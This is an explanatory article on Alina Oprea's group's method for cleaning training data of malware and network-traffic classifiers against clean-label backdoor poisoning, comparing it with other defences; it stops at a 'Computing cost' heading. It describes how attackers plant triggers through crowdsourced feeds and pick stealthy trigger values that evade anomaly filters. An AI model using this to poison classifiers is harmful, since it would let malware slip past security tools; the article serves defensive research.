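# Alina Oprea's work on defending security classifiers against clean-label backdoors

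## The threat: poisoned training data with correct labels

Alina Oprea, a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston, works on the security of machine learning. She helped develop a way to clean the training data of programs that detect malicious files or network traffic. Her collaborators were Giorgio Severi, a former doctoral student now on Microsoft's AI Red Team, the research scientist Simona Boboila, and co-authors at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Peraton Labs and the US Army Research Laboratory. The method counters clean-label backdoors, in which an attacker slips altered samples into the training data while every label stays correct. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) presented the method at MILCOM, the IEEE's military communications conference, in Los Angeles in October 2025. A longer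 preprint with the same title went online in July 2024 and reached its fourth version in May 2025. Only the preprint has experiments on malware files. The six-page conference paper covers only network traffic, but it tests more rival defences and discusses attackers who adapt.

### Where the training data comes from

A security classifier labels samples as benign or malicious. A sample might be a Windows program or half a minute of one computer's network connections. The classifiers discussed here take as input a fixed list of numbers, called features, that software computes from each sample. A file's features include its size and number of sections, while traffic features include how many connections used each protocol and how many bytes they carried. A learning algorithm trains a model on many of these lists, each with a label, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Oprea's group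 works with two types of model: gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and small neural networks.

Training a malware classifier requires tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, according to Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones, and the output of different compilers. Security companies therefore often rely on crowdsourced feeds, the best known of which is VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can upload a file, more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklisting services inspect it, and the service may pass its contents on to paying customers.

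An attacker can upload files like any other user but cannot choose their labels, because antivirus engines assign them. A harmless program will be labelled harmless, and it is hard to get dozens of independent engines to pass known malware. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this a realistic threat model in a taxonomy Oprea co-wrote of attacks on machine learning, and gives the example of malware files sent to threat-intelligence platforms.

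Attackers poison network traffic data differently. An attacker who controls software on a monitored network can make that software open extra connections, which the network's operator records with the rest of the traffic and later uses to train a classifier. Here too, the attacker supplies data and someone else labels it.

### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is a hidden rule planted in a model through its training data. The trigger is the pattern of feature values that activates the rule, making the model classify any sample with that pattern as benign, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) describes early backdoor research on images, in which the attacker added a small patch of bright pixels to some training pictures and also changed those pictures' labels. An attacker who works through a public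 feed cannot change the labels.

A clean-label attack works without falsifying labels. The attacker adds the trigger to benign samples and lets them enter the training data, where they are correctly labeled "benign." From these poisoned samples, or poisons, the model learns to associate the trigger with the benign class. The attacker later adds the same trigger to malware, which the model then misclassifies as benign. Because the poisons' other features are also harmless, the model could learn to label them correctly without using the trigger, so clean-label attacks generally need more poisons than attacks that falsify labels.

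An invented example shows how researchers score such an attack. A company trains a model on 10,000 samples, and an attacker has planted the trigger in 100 of the benign ones. The poisoning rate, meaning the poisons' share of the training set, is 1%. For testing, the company holds back 2,000 benign and 200 malicious samples. A clean model, one trained without the poisons, catches 180 of the 200. Now the attacker adds the trigger to those 180, and the backdoored model calls 144 of them benign. The attack success rate is 144 out of 180, or 80%. The 20 malicious samples that the clean model missed do not count, since they would have slipped through anyway. (The conference paper's one-line definition leaves this condition out; the 2023 paper on the traffic attack spells it out.)

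Suppose the company tests the backdoored model on the same samples without the trigger. It catches 180 of the 200 malicious ones, just as the clean model did, and raises a false alarm on 60 of the 2,000 benign ones. Three more measures follow:

- The false positive rate is the share of benign samples that the model calls malicious: 60 out of 2,000, or 3%.
- Recall is the share of malicious samples that it catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, here 180 out of 240, or 75%.
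- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90), or about 82%. It is low whenever either of the two is low.

These figures don't show the backdoor because no test sample carried the trigger. Real attacks are almost as hard to detect from results on clean data. In Severi and colleagues' traffic experiments, poisoning changed the F1 score on clean botnet data by less than 0.037 on average.

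### The two attacks

Oprea's group built the attacks before the defence. It published an attack on malware classifiers at the USENIX Security conference in 2021 and one on network traffic classifiers at ACSAC, another security conference, in 2023.

First, both attacks put the trigger in the features that matter most to the classifier, because features the model ignores would have little effect on its predictions. To estimate importance, both can use SHAP, which divides the credit for a model's prediction among the features and can work from the model's outputs alone. In the traffic attack, the attacker can also do without the victim's model by training a decision tree on their own data and using the features that matter most to the tree. On the botnet data, the decision tree worked better on average than SHAP. Keeping the model secret therefore does not keep its important features secret.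 A defender can run the same estimate to learn roughly where a trigger is likely to be.

Second, all the poisoned samples are labelled benign. The attacker wants malware to pass as benign, so the classifier has to associate the trigger with that class. Only the labelling engines or analysts assign labels, so the attacker has to plant the trigger in samples they will label benign. A defender can therefore search only the samples with that label.

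In the 2021 paper, Severi and colleagues describe how many poisoned samples with the same values in the same few features form a dense region in that part of the feature space, and how the model shifts the boundary between classes to fit it. Defenders can look for this region, but how clearly it stands out depends on the variant of the attack.

In the conspicuous variant for malware files, called "independent", the attacker chooses the value of each trigger feature separately. The resulting combination usually occurs in no real program. In the group's experiments, three or four features were enough to separate the poisoned files from every genuine file in the data. In the stealthy variant, called "combined", the attacker uses only values that already occur together in genuine benign files. Hundreds or thousands of untouched files may then share the trigger, and a filter that removes every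 file with the trigger removes them too.

For network traffic, the conspicuous variant is the "full trigger", which adds a run of consecutive connections to benign traffic, including some that the trigger does not strictly need. The stealthy variant, the "generated trigger", uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the fields of a connection record depend on one another, to make the added connections resemble benign traffic in every respect that the trigger does not fix. It also tends to need fewer connections.

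Looking for odd individual samples is evidently not enough to catch even the cruder attack, which uses the full trigger. Severi and colleagues trained a standard anomaly detector, Isolation Forest, on data known to be clean, then ran it over traffic data with 1% poisons. Its F1 score for detecting the poisons stayed below 0.02 for both the full trigger and the generated one. The team also compared the poisoned training data with the clean original, field by field. For every type of trigger, these two datasets were more alike than the clean training and test data were, and the generated trigger gave the closest match.

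### The two datasets

The traffic experiments use the scenario with the Neris botnet (a set of hijacked computers under one operator's control) from CTU-13, a public collection of recordings from a university network. The scenario contains about nine million connections, very few of them malicious. The monitoring tool Zeek converts the recorded packets into a log with one line per connection. Other software then summarises the log in 30-second windows for each computer inside the network, recording the number of connections by protocol and by state, the number of distinct outside addresses, and totals and extremes for packets and bytes. According to the longer preprint, each sample has 1,152 features. The conference paper reports 714 poisoned samples at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, which implies a training set of roughly 143,000 samples.

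Without poisoning, both types of model reach 99.9% accuracy on this data, which means little because nearly all of the data is benign. F1 scores are more informative, and in the attack paper Severi and colleagues measured 0.959 for gradient boosting and 0.927 for the neural network. A defended model should stay near these scores.

The EMBER malware dataset describes 1.1 million Windows program files by 2,351 features each, all drawn from static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The training portion has 600,000 labelled files, half benign and half malicious, and a file counts as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus engines on VirusTotal flagged it. The preprint tests the defence on a 10% sample of those 600,000 files. In the 2021 experiments, a clean gradient boosting model and a clean neural network both had F1 scores of about 0.99 on the full dataset.

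### What the attacker and the defender can do

In the conference paper, Severi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the classifier uses and can find out which of them matter, either by querying the victim's model or by training a substitute. The attacker can also add a small number of poisoned samples to the training data, but cannot change labels or control the rest of the training process. This rules out a scenario common in other backdoor research, where the victim downloads a ready-made model from the attacker. The group reasons that security companies are wary of outside models and prefer to control their own training.

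The data also limits what an attacker can change. An attacker on a network can add connections but cannot delete or rewrite those that other software makes. A Windows file has to keep working after it is altered. Severi and colleagues wrote a general-purpose tool to alter Windows programs without breaking them, and it could control only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features. The attack still worked with those 17, though less well.

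The defender holds the complete training set and controls how training runs. Grouping the samples and training a model many times are both practical, because decision trees and small neural networks take little compute to train. But the defender does not know the trigger and has no set of samples known to be clean. Many defences from image recognition start from such a set, which is harder to build in security because checking whether a program or a burst of traffic is harmless takes an expert's time, while almost anyone can check whether a picture shows a dog. The assumption that no clean set exists may be stricter than some companies need, as the 2021 paper mentions that vendors can mix small collections of their own vetted files into the outsourced data. A defence that works without a clean set will still serve those companies.

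The defender also has to keep false positives very low. Each one blocks a customer's legitimate program or has to be investigated by an analyst, and because benign samples far outnumber malicious ones in practice, even a small rate produces many false alarms. In the invented example, a false positive rate of 3% meant 60 false alarms beside 180 real catches. If the same model were given the same 200 malicious samples but 20,000 benign ones instead of 2,000, it would raise 600 false alarms. Precision would fall from 75% to 23% and the F1 score from 82% to about 37%. The need to avoid false positives limits how aggressively the defender can clean the training data. Removing every unusual benign sample might well remove the poisons, but the model would then have few examples of rare, harmless software or traffic and could start raising alarms about it.

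## Choosing a defence: what the alternatives need and how they fared

The defender described above has the whole training set and can retrain models with little compute, but has no clean data and can tolerate few false alarms. Most published defences require something this defender lacks. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* similarly links a defence's success in image classifiers to whether the defender has the training data, a trusted set of samples and the model's internal activations.

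Every defence also relies on assumptions about the attack. NIST cites a finding that, without such assumptions, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern in the data. For example, if a thousand benign programs share an odd header value, an attacker may have planted it, or a popular compiler may have written it.

NIST's taxonomy sorts the defences against backdoors into four families:

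- Training data sanitization removes suspicious samples before training.
- Trigger reconstruction works backwards from a trained model to the pattern that activates the backdoor.
- Model inspection and sanitization checks a trained model for a backdoor and repairs it.
- Certified defences come with a proof that a limited number of poisons cannot change a prediction.

Researchers designed most of them for image classifiers and for triggers that never vary.

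### Filters that read a network's activations

A neural network passes each sample through layers of units, and a unit's output is its activation. The activations in the last hidden layer, just before the output, summarise the features the network uses to classify the sample. In poisoned image classifiers, pictures with the trigger often have activations unlike those of other pictures with the same label. Three well-known sanitization methods rely on this difference. They need no clean data, but they need a neural network, since a gradient boosting model has no hidden layers.

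Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the activations vary most and removes the samples that lie farthest along it. SPECTRE does the same, but first estimates the mean and spread of the clean data with statistics that a few outliers cannot distort much, then rescales the activations so that clean samples vary equally in all directions and poisons stand out more. Activation Clustering splits the samples into two groups by their activations and discards the smaller group.

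Oprea's group tested all three against its own traffic attack, using a small neural network and the Neris botnet data. In the conference paper, Spectral Signatures removed 1,000 samples from a training set with 714 poisons (a poisoning rate of 0.5%) and caught an average of 4.8 poisons over five trials. With 7,152 poisons (5%), it caught 54.4. Removing 1,000 samples at random would catch about 5 and 50 respectively, so the filter was hardly better than chance.

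SPECTRE did a little better when it finished. Of the 400 samples it removed at 5% poisoning, 32 were poisons, compared with 20 expected by chance, but more than 7,100 poisons remained. When the team set it to remove 600 or more samples, it failed to finish in at least four of the five trials. Activation Clustering did not identify the poisons at any poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Its suspicious clusters held only 20 to 100 samples, fewer than the roughly 143 poisons present at even the lowest rate.

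The group suspects that small, fully connected networks arrange their activations differently from the deep networks used for images. That may be right, but the clean labels could also be a cause. The poisons are benign traffic labelled benign, so little in training pushes the network to represent them differently from other benign traffic.

A newer defence gives some support to the second explanation. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) worked with a similarly small network, with three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. They cluster each feature's contribution to the network's output instead of clustering activations. These contributions can be calculated exactly for networks built from simple piecewise linear units. They compare each cluster with the largest one, and an analyst inspects the features that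 differ most. If these look like a trigger, the defender cuts the connections that carry them into the first hidden layer.

On simulated company traffic, this removed the backdoor without harming results on normal data. However, the attacker in these tests also changed the labels. When malicious traffic is labelled benign, the trigger is the main feature that can explain the label, so its contribution has to be large. In a clean-label attack, the trigger has less to explain, so its contribution may be smaller.

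Trigger reconstruction fits this setting badly for another reason. Neural Cleanse, its best-known example, computes the smallest change that would move other samples into each class, and flags a backdoor if one class needs a much smaller change than the others. A detector with only two classes, "benign" and "malicious", leaves almost nothing to compare, so Oprea's group did not test Neural Cleanse.

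### Repairs that need clean data

A defender with some verified samples can leave the poisons in the training data and repair the trained network afterwards. In Selective Amnesia, the defender trains the network on wrong labels until it forgets both the backdoor and its proper task, then restores the task by training it on clean, correctly labelled samples. The method was made for image classification with many classes, and the group had to adapt it for two classes.

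The success of fine-tuning depended heavily on the amount of clean data. A clean set equal to 1% of the training set, or roughly 1,400 samples, did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from 0.65 to 0.30, but experts would have to verify about 7,000 half-minute traffic summaries. Even 10% did not remove the backdoor completely. The group could not try the method on gradient boosting, because there is no well-defined way to fine-tune such a model.

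PBP, short for "post-training backdoor purification", is a stronger repair designed for malware classifiers. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, start from the observation that a backdoored network's activations shift when malware carries the trigger. The repair has two phases:

1. The defender trains a fresh network on clean data while pushing the average and spread of its activations, layer by layer, towards those of the backdoored network. The parts of the network with the largest training gradients become the suspects.
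2. The defender adds random noise to the original network's weights and fine-tunes it on the clean data. In every other round, the updates to the suspect parts run in reverse, so that the network unlearns what they do.

According to the paper's abstract, attack success fell from 100% to almost 0% with clean data equal to 1% of the training set. Those figures are for an Android attack that protects a single malware family. Against the stealthy "combined" attack on EMBER, Nguyen and colleagues used 10% of the training data for the repair, and 15% to 18% of the malware with the trigger still passed as benign. The five other fine-tuning methods they tried all left the attack success rate above 99%.

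Accuracy on clean EMBER files fell from about 99% to 96.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the repaired network misclassifying benign files as malicious. Half of the test files are benign, so if these errors account for the whole loss, the false positive rate rises by about five percentage points, which few security companies could accept. On the Android data, 20 more rounds of ordinary training recovered part of the lost accuracy.

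On EMBER, almost 90% of the malware with the trigger also fooled a network trained without poisoned data. The trigger's values look so benign that they disguise malware even without a backdoor. Most of the attack's 99% success was therefore not due to poisoning, and PBP did more than undo the poisoning.

Neither repair shows whether a network has a backdoor. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a model inspection method, trains a second classifier to recognise backdoored models. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier results in which it detected the malware attack by Oprea's group fairly well, with a score of up to 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method requires training thousands of example models, and it detects backdoors but doesn't remove them.

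### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences offer the strongest guarantees, and they need neither a neural network nor clean data. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. Each poisoned sample can affect only the model trained on its part, so a few poisoned samples cannot overturn a clear majority.

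The guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned samples. In the preprint's example from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the method with 250 parts could guarantee its answers for half of the images against nine added or deleted training samples. The traffic attack uses 714 poisoned samples at a 0.5% poisoning rate. If each landed in a different part, 714 models could vote wrongly, and the defender would need at least 1,429 parts to outvote them, even if all the other models agreed. Each model would then learn from only about 100 samples, so it would be unlikely to be accurate.

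Randomized smoothing, another certified approach, adds random noise to the data so that an attacker's small changes no longer matter. In the preprint's example, it could guarantee protection for 36% of the images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against an attacker who alters up to two pixels per image. Noise strong enough to hide a larger trigger would also obscure the differences between harmless and malicious samples. The group ruled out certified defences because of the resulting loss of accuracy and false positives, but did not measure the loss on security data.

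### Filters that work on the features

A defender can also search the features directly, which works for any type of classifier. Severi, Oprea and colleagues tried this in 2021, in the paper that introduced the malware attack. They planted 6,000 poisons among EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files and limited the trigger to the 17 features an attacker can control. They assumed the defender has a small set of clean data and knows the attacker prefers important features, so they reduced the data to the 32 most important features before applying three filters.

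The first was a version of Spectral Signatures that used these features instead of activations and removed the most unusual 15% of benign samples. Removing 15% at random would catch about 900 of the 6,000 poisons. The filter caught between 904 and 962 in five of the six tests and only 328 in the other, and it also deleted 45,000 genuine benign files each time.

HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, looks for dense groups of similar samples, which many copies of one trigger should form. The team then removed samples with a probability that depended on how well they fitted their cluster. This removed up to 3,825 poisons, but also 93,000 to 138,000 genuine files, roughly a third to almost half of the benign data. Against the combined attack, it removed a smaller share of the poisons than of the genuine files.

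Isolation Forest did much better. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats samples that end up alone after a few splits as anomalies. Against the two conspicuous "independent" attacks, it removed all 6,000 poisons and only 4% to 5% of the genuine benign files. This cleaning raised the share of malware with the trigger that a LightGBM gradient boosting model caught from between 56% and 59% to 99%.

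Reducing the data to important features was essential. On all 2,351 features, Isolation Forest found only about 1% of the poisoned samples, because the trigger's few odd values were hard to detect among thousands of ordinary ones. The 2025 method also begins by discarding most features.

The combined attack defeated Isolation Forest even on the reduced data. Its trigger blends in with genuine files, so the filter caught just 204 of 6,000 poisons aimed at LightGBM and 175 of those aimed at EmberNN, the group's neural network. But the attack was also weaker here, and LightGBM still caught 83% of the malware with the trigger before any cleaning. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) also found that, on EMBER and a 2024 successor, Isolation Forest removed nearly all poisons with conspicuous values but at most about 1% of those made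 with the combined strategy.

NIST also notes that sanitization works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports working backdoors in traffic classifiers with as little as 0.001% of the training data poisoned. In a training set the size of the Neris one, that would be one or two samples, too few to form a cluster.

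### Nested Training

Before the 2025 method, Oprea had worked with researchers at Peraton Labs on Nested Training, another defence that suits any classifier and needs no clean set. It trains an ensemble of models, each on a different subset of the training data, and removes the samples on which the models disagree. Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues first tested it in *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models* (2021), against mislabelled samples meant to degrade an intrusion detector's accuracy. An ensemble of ten models withstood the attack with up to 30% of the training data poisoned.

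Clean-label poisons are harder to expose this way, since models trained without the trigger may also classify a benign sample as benign. In *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) identified poisoned samples by their unusual sensitivity to noise in their features. A small random change can break the trigger and alter a backdoored model's output. On EMBER, Nested Training removed most of the poisons and raised accuracy on malware with the trigger from 3.42% to 93.2%.

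This large gain calls for the same caution as PBP's result on EMBER. Ho and colleagues also tested unpoisoned classifiers, which recognised only 3.57% of the malware with the trigger. The trigger was thus almost as effective without a backdoor, and Nested Training raised accuracy to 93.2% in that case too. Nested Training made the classifiers harder to fool, but the figures do not show how well it removes a backdoor that depends on poisoning.

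The sensitivity to noise can also help after training. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) add noise to each incoming sample and measure how much a poisoned model's output changes. The output should change most for samples with the trigger. The defender has to choose the amount of noise carefully, because too little leaves the trigger intact and too much changes the output for every sample.

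### The missing comparisons

The table lists what each defence needs besides the training data. "Many retrainings" means the defender has to train a series or ensemble of models.

| Defence | Neural network | Clean data | Many retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE, Activation Clustering | Yes | No | No |
| Cutting active paths (Høyheim and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Selective Amnesia, PBP | Yes | Yes | No |
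| Deep Partition Aggregation | No | No | Yes |
| Isolation Forest on important features | No | Small set assumed in 2021 | No |
| Nested Training | No | No | Yes |
| The group's 2025 method | No | No | Yes |

Isolation Forest and Nested Training have the requirements most similar to those of the 2025 method, but neither version of the 2025 paper reports using them as baselines. The four alternatives that the group tested all need a neural network, so the paper has no competing defence to compare with the 2025 method on gradient boosting, the other type of model in the experiments.

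Leaving out Isolation Forest is a serious omission on malware, but it matters less on network traffic, where the method had already failed in 2023. Isolation Forest takes little compute, needs no repeated training, and had removed every poisoned malware sample from the conspicuous attacks while discarding a modest number of benign files. To be worth using instead, a more elaborate method would have to discard fewer benign files or catch the combined attack.

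The preprint mentions Nested Training as the only earlier cybersecurity defence known to its authors. It sets the method aside because it requires heavy computation and harms model performance, but gives no figures for either. The 2025 method also trains a model many times, so computation alone is not enough to decide between them. *Poisoning attacks on machine learning* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022), which Oprea co-authored, had described the same ensemble technique's performance penalty as very limited. Only a test of both methods on the same poisoned data could show which one protects a classifier better and how many false positives each produces.

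## Running the method step by step

Like Isolation Forest and Nested Training, the group's 2025 method cleans the training data before the defender trains the final model. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* covers the procedure in about a page. Severi (2024), in *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Oprea, explains it at greater length. The defender takes these steps:

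1. Rank the features by importance and keep the top few.
2. Group the samples labelled benign into clusters, using only those features.
3. Start a presumed-clean set with the largest cluster and all the malicious samples.
4. Train a model on this set, measure its loss on every other cluster, and accept the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss into the set. Repeat with the enlarged set.
5. Stop when the set contains 80% of the clusters.
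6. Remove or patch the samples in the remaining clusters, then train the final model.

### Keeping only the important features

Clustering, like Isolation Forest, works much better on a few important features than on all of them. Suppose two poisoned traffic samples have the same values for four trigger features. They still differ on many of the other 1,100 or so, because the attacker planted the trigger in different stretches of ordinary traffic, and these differences outweigh the four matches when distance is measured over all the features. If the defender keeps only the four trigger features, the distance between the samples is zero.

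To choose the features, the defender trains a decision tree to separate benign from malicious samples. The training algorithm splits the data on one feature at a time, for example by whether a computer opened more than 50 connections, and chooses the split that most reduces the entropy of the labels. Entropy measures how mixed the labels in a group are. It is 1 bit when half are benign and half are malicious, and 0 when all are the same. If a split turns a half-and-half group into two groups that are each 90% one class, entropy falls from 1 to about 0.47. The features that reduce entropy most rank highest. The defender uses the tree only to rank features, so the model trained later can be of any type.

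The group kept the top 4 features for traffic and the top 16 for files. Keeping more features makes it more likely that they include the trigger, but it also makes clusters harder to find. The conference paper recommends adjusting the number until the clustering yields "a sensible number of clusters", but doesn't define "sensible". A defender cannot adjust it by counting the poisoned samples caught, because the defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned.

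This step assumes that the attacker's trigger uses features that rank near the top of the defender's list. The group's attacks fit that assumption well, especially the version of the traffic attack that, like the defense, uses a decision tree. The version that uses SHAP is a somewhat harder test.

### Clustering the benign samples

The defender clusters only the samples labelled benign, since these include all the poisoned samples. The group used the clustering algorithm OPTICS (Ordering Points To Identify the Clustering Structure).

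OPTICS is a density-based clustering algorithm, which means it defines clusters as regions where samples lie close together, surrounded by emptier space. In DBSCAN, an older density-based algorithm, the user sets a radius and a minimum number of samples. Any sample with at least that many samples within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, along with their neighbours. A sample that is neither a core point nor within the radius of one belongs to no cluster.

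DBSCAN uses a single radius for the whole dataset. This is awkward for network traffic, where web browsing might form a dense region and occasional backups a much looser one. A radius small enough to separate groups within the dense region could split the loose one into isolated samples.

OPTICS can find both dense and loose clusters. It puts the samples in order, each time adding the one that is easiest to reach from those already in the order, and records how far away it was. The recorded distance is never smaller than the radius that the earlier sample needs to become a core point. Distances stay small within a dense group and jump at the start of the next group. On a graph of these distances, each cluster appears as a valley, which is deep if the cluster is dense and shallow if it is loose. The number of clusters therefore depends on the data, whereas Activation Clustering always makes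 two.

Poisons with the same trigger should form one of these dense groups, though the group will be looser in traffic than in files. An attacker can often set a feature of a file to an exact value, but in traffic the attacker's connections are added to whatever the computer was already doing, so totals vary from one poison to the next. Severi reports that the clustering reliably concentrated the poisons in a few clusters, but it does not identify which ones.

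Some samples may not fit any cluster. scikit-learn's *OPTICS* describes a widely used free version of the algorithm, which labels these samples −1 and requires five samples in a neighbourhood by default. Neither the conference paper nor the thesis specifies which version the group used, its settings, or what happened to the unclustered samples.

These details could change the outcome. Discarding the unclustered samples would remove some rare but genuine examples from the training data, while keeping them would also keep any poisoned samples among them. A program that mistook their label, −1, for an ordinary cluster could pick them as the largest cluster and start the presumed-clean set with them. Anyone repeating the experiments would need to check the group's code, which the conference paper links to.

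### Scoring the clusters by loss

The defender now has hundreds of clusters but no verified samples to compare them with, so the largest cluster serves as the reference. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed adds few poisoned samples, so these should fall in small clusters and the largest one should be clean. Severi writes that the largest cluster usually contains at least half of the training set. On EMBER, where only half of the files are benign, this presumably means half of the benign files.

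The malicious samples join the set because a trigger planted in them would work against the attacker.

The defender trains a first model on this set and computes its average loss on each of the other clusters. The group's main example uses log loss. Every sample in the clusters is labeled "benign", so if the model gives a sample a probability p of being benign, the sample's log loss is −ln p. The loss is 0.01 when p is 0.99, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A low average means that the model gives the cluster's samples a high probability of being benign, usually because they resemble data it was trained on.

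A poisoned cluster should have a high loss because its samples have unusual values in the features that matter most to the classifier. The model has not trained on any benign samples with those values, and it can learn to classify them as benign only from samples with the trigger.

Severi illustrates this with an experiment on the Neris data, in which OPTICS produced about 700 clusters and all the poisons were in cluster 11. The group trained a gradient boosting model on the starting set and selected the 20 clusters with the highest loss. It then trained 20 more models, each on the starting set plus one of those clusters, and measured each model's loss on all 20 clusters. The loss on cluster 11 barely improved unless the model had trained on that cluster, because the unusual traffic in the other clusters didn't contain the trigger.

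The other 19 high-loss clusters were clean. High loss therefore means that a cluster is unfamiliar, and much unfamiliar traffic is harmless. Cluster 11 differed from the others because only its own samples could lower its loss.

The expected pattern also depends on the trigger being unfamiliar to a clean model. In the tests of PBP and Nested Training, the EMBER triggers looked so benign that they disguised malware even from a model without a backdoor. Poisons with such a trigger could have a low loss from the start, so the defender might accept them early.

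### Accepting clusters in batches

Testing each cluster separately, as in the cluster 11 experiment, often identified the poisoned ones. But it requires one training run per cluster, and some experiments had more than 1,000 clusters. The group therefore accepts clusters in batches, which it calls windows.

With 700 clusters, a 5% window contains 35. In the first round, the defender trains a model on the starting set, ranks the other 699 clusters by loss, and accepts the 35 with the lowest loss. The defender then trains a second model on the enlarged set and uses it to rerank the remaining 664 clusters. After 16 rounds, the presumed-clean set contains 561 clusters, or 80%. Testing every cluster separately would take about 700 training runs.

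Ranking the clusters again in each round matters because training on one clean cluster can lower the model's loss on others. Once the model has learned from one kind of backup traffic, for example, its loss on similar backups should fall, and the defender can accept those next. Training on clean clusters doesn't lower the loss on poisoned ones in this way, so the poisoned clusters should move towards the end of the ranking.

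Through the same mechanism, accepting one poisoned cluster can lead the defender to accept others. Suppose the poisoned samples are spread over three clusters and the defender accepts one of these clusters in the tenth round. The next model learns the trigger from that cluster, so its loss on the other two falls sharply and the defender is likely to accept them soon after. The fixed-threshold version has no step for removing an accepted cluster.

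Smaller windows give more frequent rankings but require more computation. A 1% window would take about 80 rounds to reach the same point. The group chose 5% by experiment.

### Stopping at 80% or testing the change in loss

In the simpler version, the defender stops at 80% and treats all the remaining clusters as suspicious. The group chose this threshold because it worked well in their experiments, where they knew which samples were poisoned. A company using the method would not have that information.

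The threshold is based on the number of clusters rather than the number of samples. If the largest cluster contains half of the benign data, the last 140 of 700 clusters may hold only a small share of the samples, though these are the samples least like the rest. A fixed threshold marks 20% of the clusters as suspicious even when nobody has poisoned the data, so a defender cannot use the result to determine whether an attack took place.

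The preprint and the thesis add a test that can spare some of these clusters. It uses the observation from cluster 11 that the loss on a poisoned cluster falls abruptly when the model trains on that cluster. For each cluster, the defender calculates the change in loss:

Δ = loss after acceptance − loss before acceptance

The defender then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the changes recorded up to the 80% point, where most clusters should be clean, and gives every cluster a z-score:

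z = (Δ − μ) / σ

A cluster's z-score is the number of standard deviations between its change and the average. To get z-scores for the last 140 clusters, the defender has to accept them too, which takes about four more rounds.

In an invented example, the average change in loss is −0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The loss on a clean cluster falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so Δ is −0.15 and z is about −0.3. On a poisoned cluster it falls from 0.90 to 0.10, so Δ is −0.80 and z is about −4.7. A poisoned cluster should have a strongly negative z-score.

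The thesis gives the condition as z ≤ z_t, with the threshold z_t set to 2σ. This cannot be right if taken literally. A z-score is already measured in standard deviations, so the threshold should be a plain number, and z ≤ 2 would flag both clusters in the example and nearly every other cluster. The condition that fits the reasoning is z ≤ −2. Severi's advice to "increase" the threshold from 2σ to 1σ for stronger protection supports this reading. It makes sense only if the thresholds are negative, since −1 is higher than −2 and flags more clusters.

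Adding clusters in batches makes the test less precise than it was in the cluster 11 experiment. Thirty-five clusters enter the set together, so a clean cluster's loss may fall sharply because a similar one entered in the same round. The problem is more serious when poisons are spread over several clusters. After the model has learned the trigger from the first poisoned cluster, its loss on the others is already low before the defender accepts them. Their loss will then change little, and the test can miss them.

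### Filtering or patching the suspicious clusters

Filtering removes every sample in the suspicious clusters, both the poisons and any rare but harmless samples. The defender then trains the final model on the remaining data.

Patching keeps the samples but overwrites their most important features with values drawn at random from the presumed-clean set. The other features and the "benign" label stay the same. If the patch covers the whole trigger, the model can no longer learn the trigger from these samples, but it can still learn from their other features.

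The defender can patch more features than the clustering used, in case the trigger extends beyond them. The conference paper and the thesis recommend patching at least as many but do not give the number patched in the experiments. The number matters because any trigger feature outside the patch remains. For example, patching 16 features would leave at least one feature of a trigger that used all 17 of the EMBER features an attacker can control.

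The source of the new values is also somewhat ambiguous. The presumed-clean set includes the malicious samples, and copying their values into samples labelled benign would train the model to associate malicious values with benign labels. In the conference paper, the group describes drawing the values from the clean clusters, which contain only benign samples, so it probably avoided this. Drawing each feature's value separately can still produce combinations that no real program or computer would show. The group suggests that generative models for tabular data could supply more realistic values, but leaves this to future work.

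### What the method requires and what it presumes

The method is model-agnostic only in the sense that it uses no weights, activations or gradients, so it works for gradient boosting as well as for neural networks. The defender must still be able to train the classifier repeatedly and read its loss on chosen samples, which requires a probability or similar score for each answer. Different types of model may also lead to different cleaned datasets, because their losses on the same cluster can differ and the defender may then accept different clusters.

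The method also places more restrictions on the data than on the model. It is designed for tables of hand-crafted features and for classifiers with two classes, one of which the attacker cannot poison.

The group claims that the method needs no clean dataset, which is true in the sense that no expert has to verify samples beforehand. But the defender assumes from the start that the largest cluster and all the malicious samples are clean, and no later step checks either assumption. If the largest cluster contained enough poisoned samples, even the first model would learn the trigger. Its loss on other poisoned clusters would then be low, and the defender would accept them among the first. A small verified set could guard against this, for example by showing whether the first model's errors on known harmless samples look normal.

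### Computing cost

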